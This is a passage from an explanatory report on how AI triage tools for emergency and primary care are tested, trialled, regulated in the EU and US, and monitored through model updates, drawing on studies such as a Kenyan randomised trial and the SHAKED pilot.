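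| How the nurse uses the tool | Emergencies caught |
|---|---|
| Upgrades every flagged patient and otherwise keeps her own grade | 86 |
| Adopts the tool's answer every time | 80 |
| Acts on half of the flags she disagrees with and otherwise keeps her own grade | 76 |
| Ignores the tool | 66 |
| Ignores flags she disagrees with, but relaxes about patients without a flag | 60 |

The tool scores 80% on old records in every row, but in the last row the patients would be safer without it. The nurse may also ask fewer questions or write shorter notes because she expects the tool to do the grading. The tool would then have less information than it had in the test, and might flag fewer than 80.

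*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that too much trust in these systems has already caused problems where they were deployed before being adequately evaluated. Good average performance hid rare but serious failures, and the clinicians who received the advice did not reliably catch them.

Press reports can describe a test on records as a trial. MedicalBrief links to a Guardian article that describes the Boston study of o1 as a "Harvard trial of emergency triage diagnoses". The model's answers did not affect anyone's care, and the researchers called for prospective trials.

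### Four stages of testing

A hospital can limit the risk by introducing a tool in stages, each of which answers a question that the previous one could not.

| Stage | Question | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside normal care | Does the tool work on patients arriving now, with the information available at the time? | More missed emergencies than the limit set in advance, or answers that arrive too late to use |
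| Supervised use | What do staff do with the answers? | Staff follow dangerous advice, or stop using the tool |
| Controlled trial | Do patients do better than they would without it? | More harm in the group with the tool, or too little benefit to justify the extra alarms |
| Monitoring after release | Does it keep working? | A rise in missed emergencies, or a new version that fails its retest |

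*Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* describes a silent trial of ChatGPT, running GPT-4, at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh. Emergency physicians triaged patients as usual, and a research assistant then entered the same patients' details into ChatGPT. When the physician and ChatGPT disagreed, the consultant on duty graded the patient without seeing either answer.

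This design can miss errors that the physician and the model share, because the consultant reviewed only disagreements. If both mistook a torn aorta for a pulled muscle, nobody would have looked at the case again. Having the consultant also review a random sample of agreements would give an estimate of how common these errors are. Researchers also need a rule for when to alert clinicians during a silent trial, since they can't ethically ignore a credible warning that someone in the waiting room is dying.

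SHAKED, a decision-support system built on several language models, has reached the stage of supervised use in an emergency department. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes a four-week pilot in a large specialist hospital. The system fitted safely into the department's work, but clinicians used it less and less during the pilot.

Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) gives a more enthusiastic account from Rambam hospital in Haifa, which had been using the system for six months. The system's developers say it cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist by 25 minutes. Checking those claims would require a comparison with similar patients treated without the system, and figures on how often staff used it. If use kept falling, something else may have shortened the waits.

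Google's AMIE, a chatbot designed for medical conversations, has been through a similar stage in primary care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with about 100 clinic patients (98 in the version published in The Lancet). Physicians watched the conversations and could step in, and there was no comparison group. The study can show that supervised use is feasible, but not that AMIE is safe without supervision or that patients did better because of it. Even if none of 98 patients were harmed, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3%.

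**Controlled trials.** As of December 2026, no randomised trial of a general-purpose language model in emergency triage appears to have been published. The closest is a trial in Kenyan primary care, described below.

Randomising individual patients is awkward in a triage trial because when a tool moves one patient up the queue, others wait longer, including patients in the comparison group. Researchers would do better to randomise whole departments or shifts. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes another difficulty, the choice of outcome. Deaths matter most, but many things besides the tool affect them. The time to treatment for a heart attack is easier to link to triage, though it matters less in itself.

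Missed emergencies are hard to find after a tool is released because their records look like those of ordinary patients who went home. If one in 500 unflagged patients is a missed emergency, a reviewer who reads 100 of their records at random has an 82% chance of finding none. Searching for patients who returned within days, moved unexpectedly to intensive care or died, and then checking how the tool graded them, is more efficient.

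Reviewers who judge a tool's alarms only by outcomes can also mistake a correct alarm for a false one when quick treatment prevents harm. They should record the treatment too, how often staff overrode the tool, and how long patients it didn't flag waited.

### A randomised trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language-model assistant at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, saw the patients. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and automatically offered advice, which the officers could ignore.

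The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. Adjusting for differences between clinics and officers reversed the direction of the result. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the data were compatible with anything from 45% lower to 8% higher. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, with one clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the tool group and 401 to the other, and another contributing 90 and 585. This imbalance could make the raw comparison misleading, but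 a benefit that appears only after adjustment is less convincing than one visible in the raw counts.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the tool. However, the tool made no clear difference to how patients fared.

One reason may be that the officers often didn't follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 of the 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. They therefore did not fully follow it in at least 723 of the 918 cases where it was sound. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of all 1,000 cases. It also considered the advice in another 42 alerts unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so the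 officers would have been wrong to follow every alert.

The trial provides little evidence about rare but serious outcomes. It recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, none of which reviewers attributed to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. Serious illness is more common in emergency departments than in clinics, so a triage trial might need fewer patients.

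### Before and after an AI triage tool

Andrew Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool in use at three American emergency departments. The tool recommends a triage level, which the nurse can accept or reject. Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage* reports that the tool is not a large language model, so its results are not evidence that general-purpose models can triage. The study is still a useful example of how to measure a tool's effect on a working department.

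The researchers compared periods before and after the departments introduced it. According to figures from iatroX, a company that writes about clinical AI, the study covered 174,648 visits. The share of critical care patients whom nurses identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 to 8 minutes.

The first change amounts to 43 more patients identified in every 1,000 who need critical care, a worthwhile gain if the tool caused it. But staffing, season or policy could also have differed between the two periods. Nurses may have upgraded more patients overall, although shorter waits suggest that the departments were not overloaded.

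A stronger design would introduce the tool to one department at a time, in random order. Researchers could then compare departments that had the tool with those that did not yet have it, and separate its effect from changes that affected all of them. Independent replication would also help. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), a related economic evaluation that includes Taylor, has eight authors, three of whom work for the company Danaher Diagnostics.

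### Three uses that need different proof

A tool used as a second check on a nurse has to catch emergencies that the nurse would miss, so its overall accuracy matters less than whether its mistakes differ from the nurse's. Combining two sources of predictions does not always help. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a study that compared a machine-learning model with more than 500 nurses across nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Adding the nurses' predictions of who would be admitted did not significantly improve the model's own.

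This model predicted whether patients would be admitted, not whether they were in danger, and it had trained on more than a million earlier visits. A general-purpose model might therefore complement nurses better or worse than this one did. A trial should have nurses record an urgency grade before seeing the tool's, and count how many of the changes they then made were correct.

**Sorting patients' messages.** Staff will eventually read every message, so the main outcome is delay. Suppose a clinic starts the day with 200 messages and reads 25 an hour. In random order, an urgent message waits about four hours on average. If a tool puts 90% of urgent messages in the first hour's reading and the other 10% in the last hour's, the average wait falls to a little over an hour, but one urgent message in ten waits more than seven hours. A trial should report the longest delays as well as the average.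 The clinic could also limit how far down the queue any message can go.

When a chatbot advises the public, nobody checks its answer before the person acts on it. Bean and colleagues' experiment showed how much can go wrong when people use a capable model, but its participants were not ill. A trial would provide better evidence if it randomised people with real symptoms to a chatbot or their usual sources of advice and followed everyone, including those who stayed at home. Recruiting only in emergency departments would miss people whom the chatbot had wrongly reassured.

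### European rules

The EU's AI Act classifies emergency patient triage systems as high-risk. Among other things, their makers will have to manage risks, document the data they used and allow for human oversight.

These requirements do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. A triage tool that counts as a medical device already has to meet the EU's device rules.

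The later date applies to devices that an independent assessor must approve. Nils Lölfing, a lawyer quoted in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026), says this means roughly Class IIa and above on the EU's scale of device risk. Triage tools outside that group are still high-risk because of their purpose, so the earlier date applies to them. Most of the models described so far use symptoms to judge how ill a patient is, so hospital products built on them would probably count as medical devices.

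The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify a program that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to an emergency mental health service is also high-risk. The triage rule does not cover software that schedules medical appointments. It may or may not cover a tool for sorting ordinary patients' messages, depending on whether the tool's purpose is to find emergencies.

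A general chatbot is harder to classify because its classification depends on the purpose its maker intends. People may ask it about chest pain even though the company never presented it as a triage tool. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

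### American rules

US law regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts such software only if it does not analyse medical images or signals, it advises a health professional, and the professional can independently review the basis of the advice instead of relying mainly on it.

The last condition is hard to meet when a language model is used in triage, because a nurse with a full waiting room has little time for an independent review, and the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer.

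Tools that advise patients directly do not qualify for this exemption. A separate exemption covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. Advice on whether chest pain needs an ambulance fits neither exemption. But software is a medical device only if its intended use is medical, and a company's description of its product is important evidence of intended use. As in Europe, a general chatbot can give the same advice as a regulated triage tool while its maker disclaims any medical purpose.

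### What studies should report

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose so that others can judge a study. They do not set a standard that a tool must meet, so a study can follow one closely and still find that the tool is unsafe. Four are especially relevant.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Examples of what it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD-LLM | Tests of language models on health tasks | Model version, prompts, and who or what scored the answers |
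| CHART | Studies of chatbots that give health advice | Exact questions, dates and settings, and the definition of a good answer |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use with real patients and staff | Users' training, how often they followed the advice, errors, and changes to the system during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | Version tested, how staff used its output, handling of poor input data, and an analysis of errors |

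The SHAKED pilot was a DECIDE-AI-style evaluation. Such studies can reveal falling use, which a table of diagnostic accuracy does not show.

### When the model changes

All four guidelines ask for details of the system tested because a result applies only to that system. A company can change a model it hosts without changing the product's name, and a hospital may not notice. For example, the early version of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested in January 2026 had been replaced by July. A new prompt, a different setting or a revised local guideline can affect results as much as a new model.

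An update can change which emergencies a model misses without changing its average score. Suppose the old and new versions each miss 8 of 200 emergencies, but only two of the missed patients are the same. The miss rate is still 4%, but the new version misses six patients whom the old one caught. Staff who had learned to double-check the kinds of patient the old version missed would now be checking the wrong people.

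A hospital could detect unannounced changes to a model by running the same 200 stored cases every week. Some answers will differ even if the model hasn't changed, because its output varies from run to run. If about 30 answers normally change, the number would rarely rise much above 40 by chance, so a week with 60 changes would be a reason to suspend the tool and ask the supplier what had happened.

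When the supplier announces a new version, the hospital should first run it on a larger set of unpublished cases and compare the two versions patient by patient. If the new version passes, the hospital should keep using the old one and run the new one silently on new patients until there have been enough emergencies to check its miss rate. A short period of supervised use should follow if the new version raises more alarms or words its advice differently. A full trial is worth repeating if the tool is given a new role, such as grading patients before a nurse has seen them.

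This is possible only if the hospital can keep using the old version in the meantime. A contract can guarantee that, or the hospital can run an open model on its own computers. Aljohani and colleagues list control over versions as one advantage of small local models. But a frozen model also keeps its faults after better models become available.

The law can make updating easier or harder. In the United States, the regulator can authorise a device maker's planned changes in advance, together with the tests each must pass. In the EU, a high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements start to apply will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A supplier with an older triage tool could therefore have a reason to delay replacing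 the model inside it, even with a safer one.
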